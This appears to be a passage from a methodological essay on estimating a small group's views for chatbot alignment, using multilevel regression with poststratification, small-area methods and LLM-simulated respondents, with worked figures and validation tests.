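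The defenders also objected to the "true" figures used to judge MRP. Even a survey of 30,000 people may include only about a hundred from Vermont, so some of MRP's apparent error is error in those figures. Lax and Phillips guessed that the real correlations were about a third higher. Yair Ghitza, who had worked with Gelman on MRP, recalculated the correlations using census counts for the population table and treating MRP estimates from the full surveys as the truth. They rose by about 40% on average. This comparison removes a lot of noise, but it would not detect an error that MRP makes with both small and large samples.

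In *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification*, Buttice and Highton replied that their question would remain even if readers disregarded their study. They said only two other published studies had tested MRP on samples this small. One covered two survey questions and the other covered six.

For M, the dispute makes the choice of z more important than the choice of software. The company should look for a fact about each of its 50 groups that predicts how the group answers, and it may need a different one for each subject. It should also be careful about finer cells, such as old members of M. Lax and Phillips found that combinations of characteristics added little to estimates for whole states, but Ghitza points out that they can matter much more for subgroups within a state.

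Caughey and Warshaw (2019) argue that direct estimates can be preferable to MRP when a researcher wants to explain opinion and avoiding bias matters more than precision. For example, someone testing whether M differs from everyone else should not rely on an estimate that the model has already moved towards everyone else's.

### When only separate totals are available

MRP needs the size of every cell, but a census office may publish only the separate totals that raking uses. Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues, in *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, faced this problem with people who have HIV in New York City. The full table was not public, to protect patients' confidentiality. They estimated it in four steps:

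1. Count the respondents in each cell of the sample and fit a model to the counts.
2. Use the model to draw 1,000 plausible sets of counts.
3. Rake each set until it matches the known totals for age, sex, borough and so on.
4. Combine each raked table with one draw of the predicted answers, which gives 1,000 estimates and an interval.

A simpler version rakes the sample's own counts once. It often gives similar estimates, but treats the resulting table as exact.

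In 500 simulated surveys averaging 800 people, the new method was nearly as accurate as MRP with the true table. Ordinary raking of the respondents' weights had larger typical errors and wider intervals. The simulation was favourable in one respect: the four characteristics in the population were essentially unrelated, so their separate totals were enough to work out the size of every cell.

The real survey had 504 participants, with young people overrepresented. People aged 60 and over made up 29.7% of the population but 10.5% of the sample. The adjustment lowered the average physical health score from 49.7 to 47.3, as one would expect after giving older people more weight.

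Separate totals help much less when a small group has an unusual age profile. Suppose 70% of the company's panel is young, but only half the country is. Raking the panel's counts to the totals for age and for M would leave M about 68% young, because the only evidence on M's ages comes from its 12 raters. With the same fitted values as before, M's estimate would be 62% instead of 57.5%. One more number from the census office, the share of M that is old, would correct this.

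Pitts and colleagues also had to simplify their model in ways that affect small groups. They left out whether someone had acquired HIV around birth, because only 2% of the population had, the same share as M. They placed 14 transgender participants, all women, in the general category for women. These choices probably made the models more stable, but they ruled out separate estimates for either group.

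### Replacing the survey answer with a choice between two AI answers

If every rater compares the same faith-affirming reply with the same secular one, the company can use MRP almost unchanged. The outcome y is 1 when the rater chooses the faith-affirming reply. Preference datasets are usually more complicated, because each person rates many pairs and the pairs cover many subjects. For rater i and comparison k, a suitable model is:

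Pr(yᵢₖ = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−ηᵢₖ)

ηᵢₖ = β + a_group[i] + a_age[i] + uᵢ + vₖ + w_topic[k] + c_group[i],topic[k]

The symbols β and a have the same meaning as before, and each of the new effects has its own bell curve:

- uᵢ is the rater effect, or how much more often this person chooses faith-affirming replies than others in the same cell.
- vₖ is the effect of the prompt and its two replies. If one faith-affirming reply is badly written, this effect can account for its low support.
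- w_topic[k] is the effect of the topic, such as bereavement or cooking.
- c_group[i],topic[k] allows a group to differ on one topic and agree with everyone else on another.

The analyst has to define y by the replies' content, not their position on the screen. If y meant "chose the left-hand reply" and the software placed replies at random, M's preference would cancel out. When the pairs don't all differ in the same way, the analyst can use a Bradley–Terry model that lets each group weight features such as religious content, brevity or caution differently.

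Leaving out the rater effect makes the data look much more informative than they are. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per rater, so at that rate M's 12 raters would make 780. A model without rater effects would treat these as if they came from 780 independent people. If a fifth of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between raters, the 780 comparisons carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. Pitts and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving each agency that recruited their participants its own effect. A company that recruits through several platforms could do the same for each platform.

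Rater effects also change the averaging step. Setting uᵢ to zero gives the probability for a typical member of a cell, which can differ from the cell's average. If a typical member has a 70% chance of choosing the faith-affirming reply and rater effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, the cell's average is about 65%. The analyst must therefore average over the distribution of rater effects in each cell before multiplying by Nⱼ.

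The company also needs a target population of prompts. If half the prompts in the dataset are about religion but only 2% of real conversations are, an unweighted average gives religion 25 times the weight it has in real use. Records of real conversations could supply the right proportions for users as a whole. But M's members may ask about different things, and the company can only find out if it knows which conversations are theirs.

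Kawano and colleagues' small-area estimates of PRISM ratings were close to this approach, but MRP on the same data would need people grouped into cells and a population count for each cell.

### MRP with text from social media

In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) applied MRP to existing social media posts. They collected Twitter (now X) accounts that mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 US election. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the user profile and ten recent posts from each of 4,459 accounts, and had it fill in a survey-style form with the person's likely age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and votes in 2016 and 2020.

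Cerina and Duch fitted a multilevel model to these labels and averaged its predictions over 117,844 cells. Because the census does not record past votes, they had to estimate the cell sizes, some of which are less than one person. Their estimates of the gap between the two parties in each state were typically off by 6 points, compared with 5 for the polling site FiveThirtyEight. When human workers labelled the same accounts, the error was 11 points. A larger sample of 30,154 accounts, with as few as five posts each, gave an error of 10 points.

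The intervals were much too narrow. They should have contained the true gap in 90% of states but did so in 65%, and in only 14% with the larger sample. Some of the model's accuracy came from using past state election results as predictors. Adding the actual national change to each state's 2016 result gives an error of only 3 points, although nobody knows the national change before the votes are counted. A value dataset has no earlier results of this kind for M.

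The labels are another source of error. Per 1,000 accounts, the language model placed about 590 more people in households earning over $100,000 than a second human labeller would be expected to. The true incomes are unknown, but a wrong label puts a person in the wrong cell. Using this method for M would mean relying on a language model to recognise M's members from a few posts. The model would probably find those who write about belonging to M, and their views may not be typical.

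MRP alone could not correct the sample, because an account's chance of being included depended partly on how its owner voted. Democrats were more common on X than among other Americans with the same characteristics. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction to the log-odds while fitting the model and removed it when predicting:

correction = log[(n₁ ÷ N₁) ÷ (n₀ ÷ N₀)]

Here n₁ and N₁ are the numbers of people in the sample and in the population who choose an option, and n₀ and N₀ are the numbers who don't. If supporters of an option are twice as likely as others to be in the sample, the correction is log 2, or 0.69, and a cell that seems evenly split becomes 33% in favour. In simulations with this kind of selection, MRP's average bias was about 9 points higher than with random sampling. The correction reduced that gap to 1.5 points.

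The formula requires N₁, the national number of supporters, which is part of what a survey is usually meant to measure. Cerina and Duch took it from national polling averages. The company would need a trustworthy national survey that had asked about the same chatbot reply. Even then, one correction for the whole country could be wrong for M. Suppose people who approve of the reply about consulting parents are half as likely as others to join the panel, except in M, where they are just as likely. The national correction would then wrongly raise M's estimate from 57.5% to about 72%.

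## Judging whether an estimate for a sparse group can be trusted

Small-area estimation and MRP can produce an estimate for group M even when the data contain almost nothing about M. The estimate comes with an uncertainty interval that is only as reliable as the model. A company should know where these methods fail, and test for each failure, before it publishes the estimate or trains a chatbot on it.

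### Groups with unusual views

Suppose 75% of M's members really approve of the reply that advises a student to consult her parents, compared with 50% of the whole panel. With 12 respondents, and with groups that typically differ from their predictions by 10 percentage points, the model shrinks M's expected estimate to 58%. Its typical error is 8.2 points, which gives:

upper end of the 95% interval = 0.58 + 1.96 × 0.082 ≈ 0.74

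The interval ends just below the group's true approval rate of 75%. It would include 75% only if at least ten of the twelve raters approved, which would happen about 39% of the time. For a group whose true approval rate is 50%, the interval would almost always include the true rate. The 95% is an average over all groups, so the intervals for distinctive groups can still miss often.

Tam (2026), in *National Versus Domain*, found this pattern in simulated labour-force surveys. The population had two million people in 13 areas, with employment rates modelled on Australia's. In the main scenario, the intervals for an area's employment rate contained the truth 84% of the time on average, but few areas were close to that average. The intervals were right 95% to 99% of the time for areas close to the national rate and almost never for areas far from it, even though areas averaged about 1,400 respondents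 each. Failure was more closely related to an area's distance from the national rate than to its population.

Tam's explanation is that the differences between areas were too small for the model to detect, so it shrank every estimate heavily. This is probably incomplete, because the intervals for unemployment did worst in the scenario that doubled those differences.

Some methods shrink the estimates for outlying groups less. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) proposes intervals for data that include such groups. But these methods need evidence that a group is an outlier. For a group with 12 respondents, the typical gap between the group's own average and the model's prediction for it is about 18 points, so M's gap of 25 points is unremarkable. With 200 respondents, the typical gap would be about 11 points, and M's would stand out. For a group as small as M, a better predictor,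 such as religious attendance, is likely to help more than these methods.

### Groups with no respondents

If the panel includes nobody from M, the estimate is only the model's prediction, which here would be 50% with an interval from 30% to 70%. The interval's width reflects how much other groups differ from their predictions, and there are no answers from M to check it against.

Such predictions can still improve a national total. In one of Tam's scenarios, 5 of the 140 strata (the subdivisions used for sampling) had no respondents. The ordinary survey estimate left them out, and its intervals for national employment never contained the true figure. The model predicted values for the five strata, and its intervals contained the true figure 96% of the time. However, Tam does not report how accurate the predictions were for those five strata.

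The company can check this on its own panel by completely deleting each large group in turn, predicting its answers and comparing the predictions with the real answers. If the predictions are typically wrong by 20 points instead of 10, M's interval should run from about 11% to 89%, which is too wide to publish as an estimate.

### Members who could not join the panel

All twelve of M's raters are online and can read the instructions, but only a quarter of M's members meet both conditions. MRP assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same answers on average, whether or not they took part. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rules out any unmeasured factor that affects the answers and differs between the survey and the population. For M, this means assuming that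 young graduates who are offline would give the same answers, on average, as those who are online.

Suppose 75% of the eligible quarter approve but only 55% of the other three-quarters do, and the model's adjustment for age and education doesn't remove the difference. The true figure for M is then 60%. If the company recruited 1,000 members of M through the same website, its estimate would be about 74%, with an interval of 3 points on either side, so the extra recruitment would make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

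Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, measured how badly this can affect MRP. They treated census survey records for nearly 1.5 million Californians as the full population and drew simulated opt-in samples of about 74,000 people, in which the chance of taking part depended partly on income. They used these samples to estimate the share of people with income-related public health coverage in each of 281 areas. The models included age, sex, ethnicity and area, but not income.

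| Error in the raw sample average | MRP's typical error for an area | How often MRP's 95% intervals contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3.5 points | 77% |
| 6 points | 5.5 points | 32% |
| 19 points | 17.5 points | 0% |

The three levels cover the range of errors that earlier research found in real online panels. An identity due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains why such a large sample did so badly. If f is the share of the population in the sample, then:

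error = correlation between taking part and the answer × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the answers

In the worst case, the correlation was only 0.089 in size, but it produced an error of:

0.089 × √(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × 0.49 ≈ 0.19

The 74,000 answers were about as informative as seven answers from a random sample. An analyst cannot calculate the correlation from the panel alone, because doing so requires the answers of people who did not take part.

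The most effective remedy was a random sample of about 7,300 people who answered the same question. Kawano and colleagues used it to estimate how a person's answer, as well as their characteristics, affected their chance of joining the opt-in sample. This reduced the typical error in the worst case to about 4 points, although the intervals still contained the truth only 77% of the time. Another method gave the opt-in sample less influence the more it disagreed with the random sample. Its intervals contained the truth 95% of the time in the worst case but only 80% in the middle case, perhaps because moderate disagreement is harder to detect.

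A company without a random sample can calculate how different the missing members would have to be to change its conclusion. If 58% of M's eligible members approve, the figure for all of M falls below half when approval among the rest is below:

(0.50 − 0.25 × 0.58) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.47

A difference of 11 points would therefore be enough. A gap that large is quite plausible, since Pew's postal and web respondents differed by 12 points in weekly religious attendance. The company should not claim that most of M approves.

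### Groups with no population count

MRP also needs the population size of every cell, but many censuses do not record caste, sexuality or religion, and stateless people may be missing from official registers.

An estimate for M alone requires the proportions within M, such as the share who are old, but not M's total size. The company needs the total size only to combine M with everyone else. A census that does not identify M provides neither the proportions nor the total size.

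When population data lack a characteristic, analysts often estimate it from a large survey that asks about it. For example, they might predict how many people of each age and level of education belong to a religion. Marbach (2026) explains in *Bounding MrP* that this assumes religion is related to age and education in the same way in the survey as in the population, and usually that the relationship is the same in every region. If people hide their caste or sexuality from interviewers, estimates of the group's size and make-up will also be wrong.

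Marbach proposes calculating the lowest and highest MRP estimates possible from any population table that matches the published totals. Suppose the company knows that half the country is old and that 2% belongs to M, but doesn't know M's age breakdown. If predicted approval is 70% among M's young members and 45% among its old ones, M's estimate could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, before allowing for errors in those predictions. The national estimate would change by only about 0.01 of a point.

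Marbach applied this method to four Swiss referendums, using each canton's party vote shares and its census table of age, sex and education. The ranges were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. In three referendums, even the least accurate set of estimates within the ranges was closer to the actual results than the estimates from ordinary MRP without party in its population table. But the ranges became much wider when the model let the effect of party vary between demographic groups. M's range includes both majority approval and majority disapproval, so the company needs a better population table before it publishes anything about M.

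### Effects that appear only in combination

An additive model has no effects for combinations of characteristics, so it can miss a view that older members of group M hold but older people in general and younger members of M do not.

Ratings of chatbots provide some evidence of such effects. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed how 252 raters in the United States and India judged the safety of 1,340 conversations. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, especially among South Asian and East Asian women. Education had an effect among Indigenous raters that it did not have in other groups. But only ten raters were Indigenous, so dividing them by education leaves very few people at some levels.

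Models with these combinations predicted the ratings about as well as additive models did. The combinations may still matter, because a large improvement for ten raters would hardly affect the accuracy for all 252.

Giordano and colleagues offer a way to detect combinations of characteristics that a model has handled badly. They calculate how much an MRP estimate would change if each respondent's answer changed slightly, and treat the results as survey weights. The analyst can then check whether the weighted sample matches the population. They tried this on a Twitter survey of 4,364 married women, 46% of whom had kept their surname. MRP reduced the national estimate to 29%. The weights matched the population well on age, education, state and decade of marriage separately, but not on the combination of education and decade of marriage. Raking matched that combination better, although it was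 not one of the raking targets.

This check shows that a combination needs attention, but the panel may have too few people to estimate its effect. Analysts often merge sparse cells, though *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) warns that their choices of which cells to merge can be arbitrary.

### What newer models gain

Structured priors let a sparse category borrow mainly from its neighbours, for example by expecting each age band to resemble the one before it:

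effect of age band j ~ normal(effect of age band j − 1, σ)

*Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) tested structured priors with 51 states, 12 age bands and 4 income levels (2,448 cells). In a simulated sample of 100, the structured prior reduced the bias in estimates for middle-aged people by nearly 10 points when the sample had far too many older people, and by a few points when it had too few. With 500 respondents, the reduction was still a few points when there were too few older people, but almost nothing when there were too many.

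In some simulations with 100 respondents and very few older people, the new prior did not reliably beat the ordinary one, and that is close to M's situation with two old raters. It also made no significant difference with three or six age bands. In every simulation, opinion changed smoothly with age, which suits this prior, but M has no obvious neighbours, so the company would have to decide which groups M resembles.

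Interaction models add effects for combinations of characteristics. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, used them to estimate turnout and voting in small American subgroups in the 2004 and 2008 elections. Ballots are secret, so there is no official record of how most of these subgroups voted. FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replications lists one preregistered replication, from 2017, and classifies its result as mixed. The replication found the same general relationship between income and voting, but with differences in particular states. The broad pattern is therefore better supported than the estimate for any single subgroup.

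Machine-learning versions of MRP search for combinations automatically. One popular method, BART, adds the predictions of many small decision trees. An earlier study reported that it reduced MRP's errors by 20% to 30%. In *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, Goplerud (2024) found that a coding mistake had added random noise to the MRP estimates. After he corrected it, ordinary MRP's average error was only 1% to 5% larger than BART's across Buttice and Highton's 89 policy questions. Adding interactions to MRP reduced its error by about 2% to 3% with samples of 1,500 to 4,500, making it roughly as accurate as BART.

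If the original error is 5 points, a 3% reduction is 0.15 of a point. These are errors for whole states, where mistakes about different subgroups can cancel out, so the gain could be larger for a group like M. But Goplerud did not test that, and two people provide little information about M's old members, whichever model is used.

### Four tests before publication

The company should begin by reporting how much of the estimate comes from M's own raters. In a Fay–Herriot model, this share is the weight g. In MRP, the company can change one of M's twelve answers from approval to disapproval and refit the model. The change lowers M's own average by 8.3 points, so if the estimate falls by 2.7 points, the weight is about 0.32 (2.7/8.3). Giordano and colleagues' software calculates such effects without refitting.

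The company should then calculate what the estimate would have been if all of M's raters had agreed, and if all had disagreed. With a weight of 0.32 and a prediction of 50%, the estimate could range from 34% to 66%, so M's answers can determine which side has the majority. In the earlier example that used religious attendance, the prediction was 65% and the weight 0.11, so the estimate would have been between 58% and 69% whatever M's raters said. The company should not publish such an estimate as M's opinion, because it would have shown majority support even if all twelve raters had disagreed. It could publish the estimate as a prediction from attendance.

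Next, much as Buttice and Highton did with states, the company can take a group with several hundred raters, keep twelve at random, and check whether the model recovers the group's known average. It should repeat the draw perhaps 200 times for each large group. It should not publish if the estimates are typically further from the known averages than the pooled average is, or if the 95% intervals contain the known averages much less than 95% of the time. It should also check the groups with the most unusual views separately. If their intervals usually miss the known averages, the company should publish M's estimate only beside the much wider interval from M's own answers.

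The twelve should sometimes be an unrepresentative selection, such as nine graduates and three non-graduates, or only people who are online every day. Otherwise the test will miss the problems that recruitment causes. The company should judge the model by its error in estimating the group's average. *Survey Statistics*, a post on Gelman's blog, warns that the model that best predicts individual answers may not be the one that best estimates a population average.

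A third test is to vary t, the typical difference between groups and their predictions:

| Assumed t | Estimate for M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 43% to 62% |
| 10 points | 58% | 42% to 74% |
| 20 points | 66% | 43% to 89% |

The company should publish a claim only if it holds for every plausible value of t. Here, none of the three values supports the claim that most of M approves. The company also could not rule out 75% approval, because the last interval includes it.

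The analyst should set t directly, as in the table, instead of only loosening the model's prior for t. When Tam tried a much weaker prior, the share of intervals that contained the truth changed by at most 1.5 points, because the data from 140 strata had already determined t. The intervals for distinctive areas still missed the truth, so an estimate can be wrong even if it barely moves when the prior changes.

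The strongest test is an oversample, a survey that interviews more members of a small group than its population share would give. With 200 randomly chosen members of M, the company would have a direct estimate with a standard error of about 3 points, and could publish that in place of the model's figure. It probably cannot afford this for all 50 groups, but it could oversample five sparse groups chosen at random and compare the results with the model's intervals. If two or more of the five fell outside their intervals, the company should not publish the model's estimates for any of the sparse groups, because this would happen only about 2% of the time if the model were sound, ignoring the small errors in the oversamples.

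The oversample has to reach people who are offline and interview them in their own language. If the company recruited the oversample through the same website, agreement with the model would be no evidence that the model is right about the three-quarters of M who could not have joined the panel.

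## Filling gaps with simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to answer as a member of a group would. Some researchers hope to use simulated respondents where surveys reach too few people. Generating 200 answers with a language model is much cheaper than interviewing 200 more members of group M. Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

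### How a simulation produces an estimate

Suppose the company wants to know how many members of M approve of the reply that advises a student to consult her parents. It could simulate the answer in four steps:

1. Divide M into cells, such as young and old members, and look up their sizes.
2. Write a prompt for each cell that describes a person and asks the question.
3. Collect many answers, or record the probability that the model assigns to each option.
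4. Average the answers in each cell and weight the cells by size.

If the model approves 80% of the time when answering as a young member of M and 50% of the time as an old one, and half of M is old:

simulated estimate for M = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

The last step is the same as in MRP, but a language model instead of a regression supplies the predictions. With 1,000 simulated answers, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The standard error measures only the randomness in the model's output, so if the model is wrong about M, collecting more answers would not correct it.

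Unless the researcher supplies survey answers, the model's only information about M comes from its training text. Groups missing from surveys are often underrepresented there too. People who are offline write little of the web, and training-data filters can delete text in small languages and dialects. Outsiders may have written much of the remaining text about M.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemma 4 to answer the World Values Survey as a typical human, and its answers resembled those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of that country, but not far enough to match them.

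### Personas built from survey answers

Abels and colleagues then described people to the model by their values instead of their nationality or age. They sampled real respondents from the World Values Survey and took their answers to ten questions that researchers use to map countries' values. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The sentence had to imply no more than the answer did. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not suggest that the person was conservative about everything. Predictions were worse without this precaution. The sentences from one respondent formed a persona, and the researchers averaged the model's answers over many personas.

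The researchers tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the same survey, covering the United Kingdom and nine countries with unusual combinations of values. In most cases, the value personas gave more accurate national averages than prompts that named the country or described people's demographics. Accuracy improved most for countries usually under-represented in training text, such as Ghana.

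A few personas produced much of the improvement, which is encouraging for M. The company could turn its twelve raters into twelve personas and estimate their answers to questions it never asked them. But the personas would have the same recruitment bias as the panel, and a group with no respondents would have no personas. The test was also fairly favourable to the method, because the personas already contained information about attitudes to religion and authority, and some of the questions were about religion and trust in institutions. Preferences between chatbot replies may be harder to predict.

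The simulated answers were also much less varied than real ones. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, spreads them out but also changes their average. Abels and colleagues corrected for this with the formula:

new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(β × k)

T controls the spread, and β is set to keep the average unchanged. Suppose the model assigns 5%, 80%, 10% and 5% to the four options on a scale, for an average of 2.15. With T = 2 alone, the average rises to 2.33. Adding β ≈ −0.25 restores the average to 2.15 and changes the percentages to 18%, 57%, 16% and 9%. The researchers chose T for each question using people's answers to the other questions, and the spread then came much closer to that of real respondents.

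### Calibration on human answers

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used human answers to correct the model's output directly. If a model predicts that 60% of people trust doctors "a lot" but the real figure is 25%, that answer option gives one pair of numbers, 60 and 25, and every other option gives another. The researchers used a regression to estimate how the real percentages relate to the predicted ones, then adjusted the model's predictions for new questions accordingly.

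The researchers tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, including OpinionQA. They measured performance with OpinionQA's alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 100. Calibration raised the score in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16 points. It often needed only one to ten examples, each containing one group's answers to one question. Adding demographic information to the prompt without calibration did not consistently help.

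Much of the average gain from calibration came from correcting poor ways of questioning the models. Calibration raised the five main models' scores from about 64 to 85 when the researchers asked for a single answer several times and counted the results, but only from about 80 to 85 when they asked the models to state percentages directly.

The results for individual regions are also less encouraging than they look, because the prompts did not mention any region. The calibrated answer to a question was therefore the same for every region, and it happened to be closer to African opinion than the original answer was. Calibration raised the average score from 81 to 89 for Western Africa and from 74 to 86 for Southern Africa, but lowered it from 86 to 84 for Northern Europe. For M, a single answer for all regions would be another version of the pooled estimate.

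### Training data generated from surveys

PLURAL uses survey answers to train a model rather than to prompt it. Agarwal and colleagues started with its survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries, kept only the questions about how people ought to behave, and selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not.

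The researchers trained a small Llama model separately for each of five countries and compared its advice with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of values among middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In a separate comparison for India, data based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, and data based on invented personas by 7.0%. This suggests much of the useful information came from the real respondents.

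People in India, Japan and Brazil also judged which replies were more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's replies over the original model's in 66% of comparisons, though the result for Brazil, 58%, was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues could not run this check in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

The trained models were still too similar to one another. They kept only about 18% of the variation between countries' real profiles, and a different training method raised this to 30%. Smaller groups can go missing earlier, when the sample is drawn. A sample of 100 people includes two members of M on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. The researchers matched each sample to its country by sex, age and education, which does not guarantee that it includes anyone from M.

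### Simulated twins of real people

*PRISM-X* compares simulated respondents with the people they were meant to imitate. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned to talk to four versions of a chatbot and rank them. The researchers had GPT-4o, now an old model, play each participant, based on the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how AI should behave.

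Overall, the simulated twins gave the four chatbots scores that correlated almost perfectly with the scores from people (0.98 to 0.99). They were much worse at predicting what each person preferred:

| Source of the prediction | Matched the person's first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings of the same conversations | 69% |

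An overall result, even an accurate ranking, reveals little about a group as small as M. Individual errors can also cancel out in an average, but only if they go in different directions, and many of the twins' errors went in the same direction. In their own conversations, the twins ranked the first chatbot shown to them best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, although the order was random. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one chatbot, but the bias still hides what a particular group prefers.

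The twins also raised different subjects from people, more often general policy debates such as universal basic income. Only people raised abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. The difference in variety was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people's messages varied most and the twins' were very alike. A company that used such twins to study how M's members talk about bereavement could miss most of what those members would say. More advanced simulators may do better, but these twins already had a description written by the person, which the company lacks for M's missing members.

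### Adding more attributes to the prompt

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested whether describing a respondent in more detail makes a model's answers more accurate. They gave five small open models every combination of up to nine attributes, such as age, race and education, and had them predict how people would rate the toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness of a text, or which emotion they would attribute to it.

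The models' agreement with people was usually highest when the description included one to three attributes, and it was never highest with the full description. On toxicity, the Mistral model's agreement rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with political affiliation and LGBTQ status, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On politeness, adding race alone reduced the Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

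We would expect some of this pattern by chance, because eight attributes have 255 possible combinations and at least one of the 254 besides the full set will probably look better. But on toxicity, the full set was also significantly worse than the best combination for most models. The study covered only English, and its models had at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models may use the extra details better.

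The attributes that most affected people's ratings did not reliably help the models. So even if the company knows that religion matters to its members, it can't assume that including religion in M's prompt will help. It has to try different prompts and compare M's answers with human ones.

### Equal weights for simulated groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, simulated whole countries without using any survey answers. For each question in GlobalOpinionQA, their method divides a country into groups by characteristics such as age, gender and religion, then generates a persona and several points of view for each group. A language model predicts an answer from each point of view, and the method averages the answers within and then across groups.

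The researchers compared weighting the groups by population with weighting them equally. Equal weighting came slightly closer to the countries' real answers for all four models, reducing the average Jensen–Shannon distance by 0.002 to 0.008 from starting values of about 0.28.

This does not mean that equal weighting represents small groups more fairly. The target was each country's actual distribution of answers, in which every person counts about equally. Equal weighting can come closer only if it offsets errors in the simulation. Suppose 75% of M and 40% of everyone else really want the faith-affirming reply, so national support is 40.7%, but the simulation puts the two figures at 70% and 30%:

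population weights: 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 30% = 30.8%, an error of 9.9 points

equal weights: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, an error of 9.3 points

Equal weighting comes closer because M's high figure happens to offset the low figure for everyone else. If the simulation had put everyone else at 35%, population weighting would have been much closer.

Wu and colleagues suggest that equal weighting did better because larger groups had larger errors. However, they measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, so an accurate simulation of a group with unusual views would count as an error. They also caution that equal weighting is not a universal rule for fairness.

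The population weights were approximate because the method multiplies separate percentages, as if characteristics were unrelated. If M is 2% of the country and all its members follow a religion that 3% of the country follows, the method would estimate that combination at 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of the population instead of 2%. A language model also removes combinations it rates as implausible, and Wu and colleagues warn that this can delete real minorities.

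### Validation needs the missing answers

To check whether a simulation of M is accurate, the company needs answers from M, and it has too few. If nine of its twelve raters from M approve, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%, so simulations that put it at 50% and at 90% would both pass.

Researchers usually test simulations where survey data already exist. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) introduces a benchmark of eleven public datasets, mostly from North America and Europe because large public surveys are easier to find there. Wu and colleagues could check 79% of their simulated groups against individual survey records, but the rest were in 17 countries with no public records. The simulation of the Global Preference Survey left out most speakers of minority languages. Even if the model did well in all these tests, the company would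 still have to assume that it is as accurate for M as for groups that surveys reach.

A simulation can also leave out part of a group without any obvious sign. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, used simulated Koreans to estimate how many people in each age group use services such as YouTube. The personas included nobody under 19, so every simulated "teenager" was 19, while the real survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19. On average, the simulated figures were 7 points away from those for real 19-year-olds and 12 points away from those for all real teenagers. The 7-point figure is imprecise because only 75 real respondents were 19.

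### Using a simulation as one predictor among others

A simulation is safer as an auxiliary variable, because human answers from other groups can then determine how much influence it gets. Kim tested this with a Korean survey of 8,675 people, divided into 14 groups by sex and age. He drew small samples, hid one group at a time and tried to estimate its answers. The simulated answers came from Google's Gemini and a Korean model, EXAONE. These are the average errors for the hidden groups when the sample had 50 people:

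| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| EXAONE's answers, uncorrected | 14.4 points |
| Ordinary MRP | 11.1 points |
| MRP with EXAONE's answers as a predictor | 10.3 points |
| MRP with a more detailed age and sex model | 9.9 points |
| EXAONE's answers, corrected using the other groups | 9.5 points |
| MRP with Gemini's answers as a predictor | 8.3 points |

With 800 people, ordinary MRP's error fell to 4.6 points, and adding Gemini's answers reduced it by another 0.9 points. The uncorrected simulation's error stayed at 14.4 because it didn't use the additional respondents' answers. Kim designed the versions of MRP with simulated predictors after seeing the results of his preregistered comparison, so they need testing on other data. Their 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the true figure only 80% to 89% of the time even with no group hidden. And media use may be easier to simulate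 than moral judgments.

In the company's MRP model, the simulated answer would take the place of z, the fact about each group that helps to predict its opinions:

predicted log-odds for a group = baseline + γ × (simulated log-odds − average simulated log-odds)

The company would simulate all 50 groups with the same prompt and estimate γ from the human answers. If the simulation does not predict real differences between groups, γ will be close to zero. If it exaggerates them, γ will be below 1. Suppose the baseline and the average simulated approval are both 50%, and the simulation puts M at 80%. With γ = 0.4, the prediction for M falls to about 64%. If groups typically differ from such predictions by 10 points, combining this prediction with the twelve raters' 75% gives about 67%.

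γ corrects errors that the simulation makes for groups in general. It cannot correct a stereotype that applies only to M, and M's twelve answers are too few to reveal one. As with other predictors in MRP, the simulation may work better for some subjects than for others, so the company should estimate γ separately for each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes language models as "unevenly informative auxiliary signals" for this reason.

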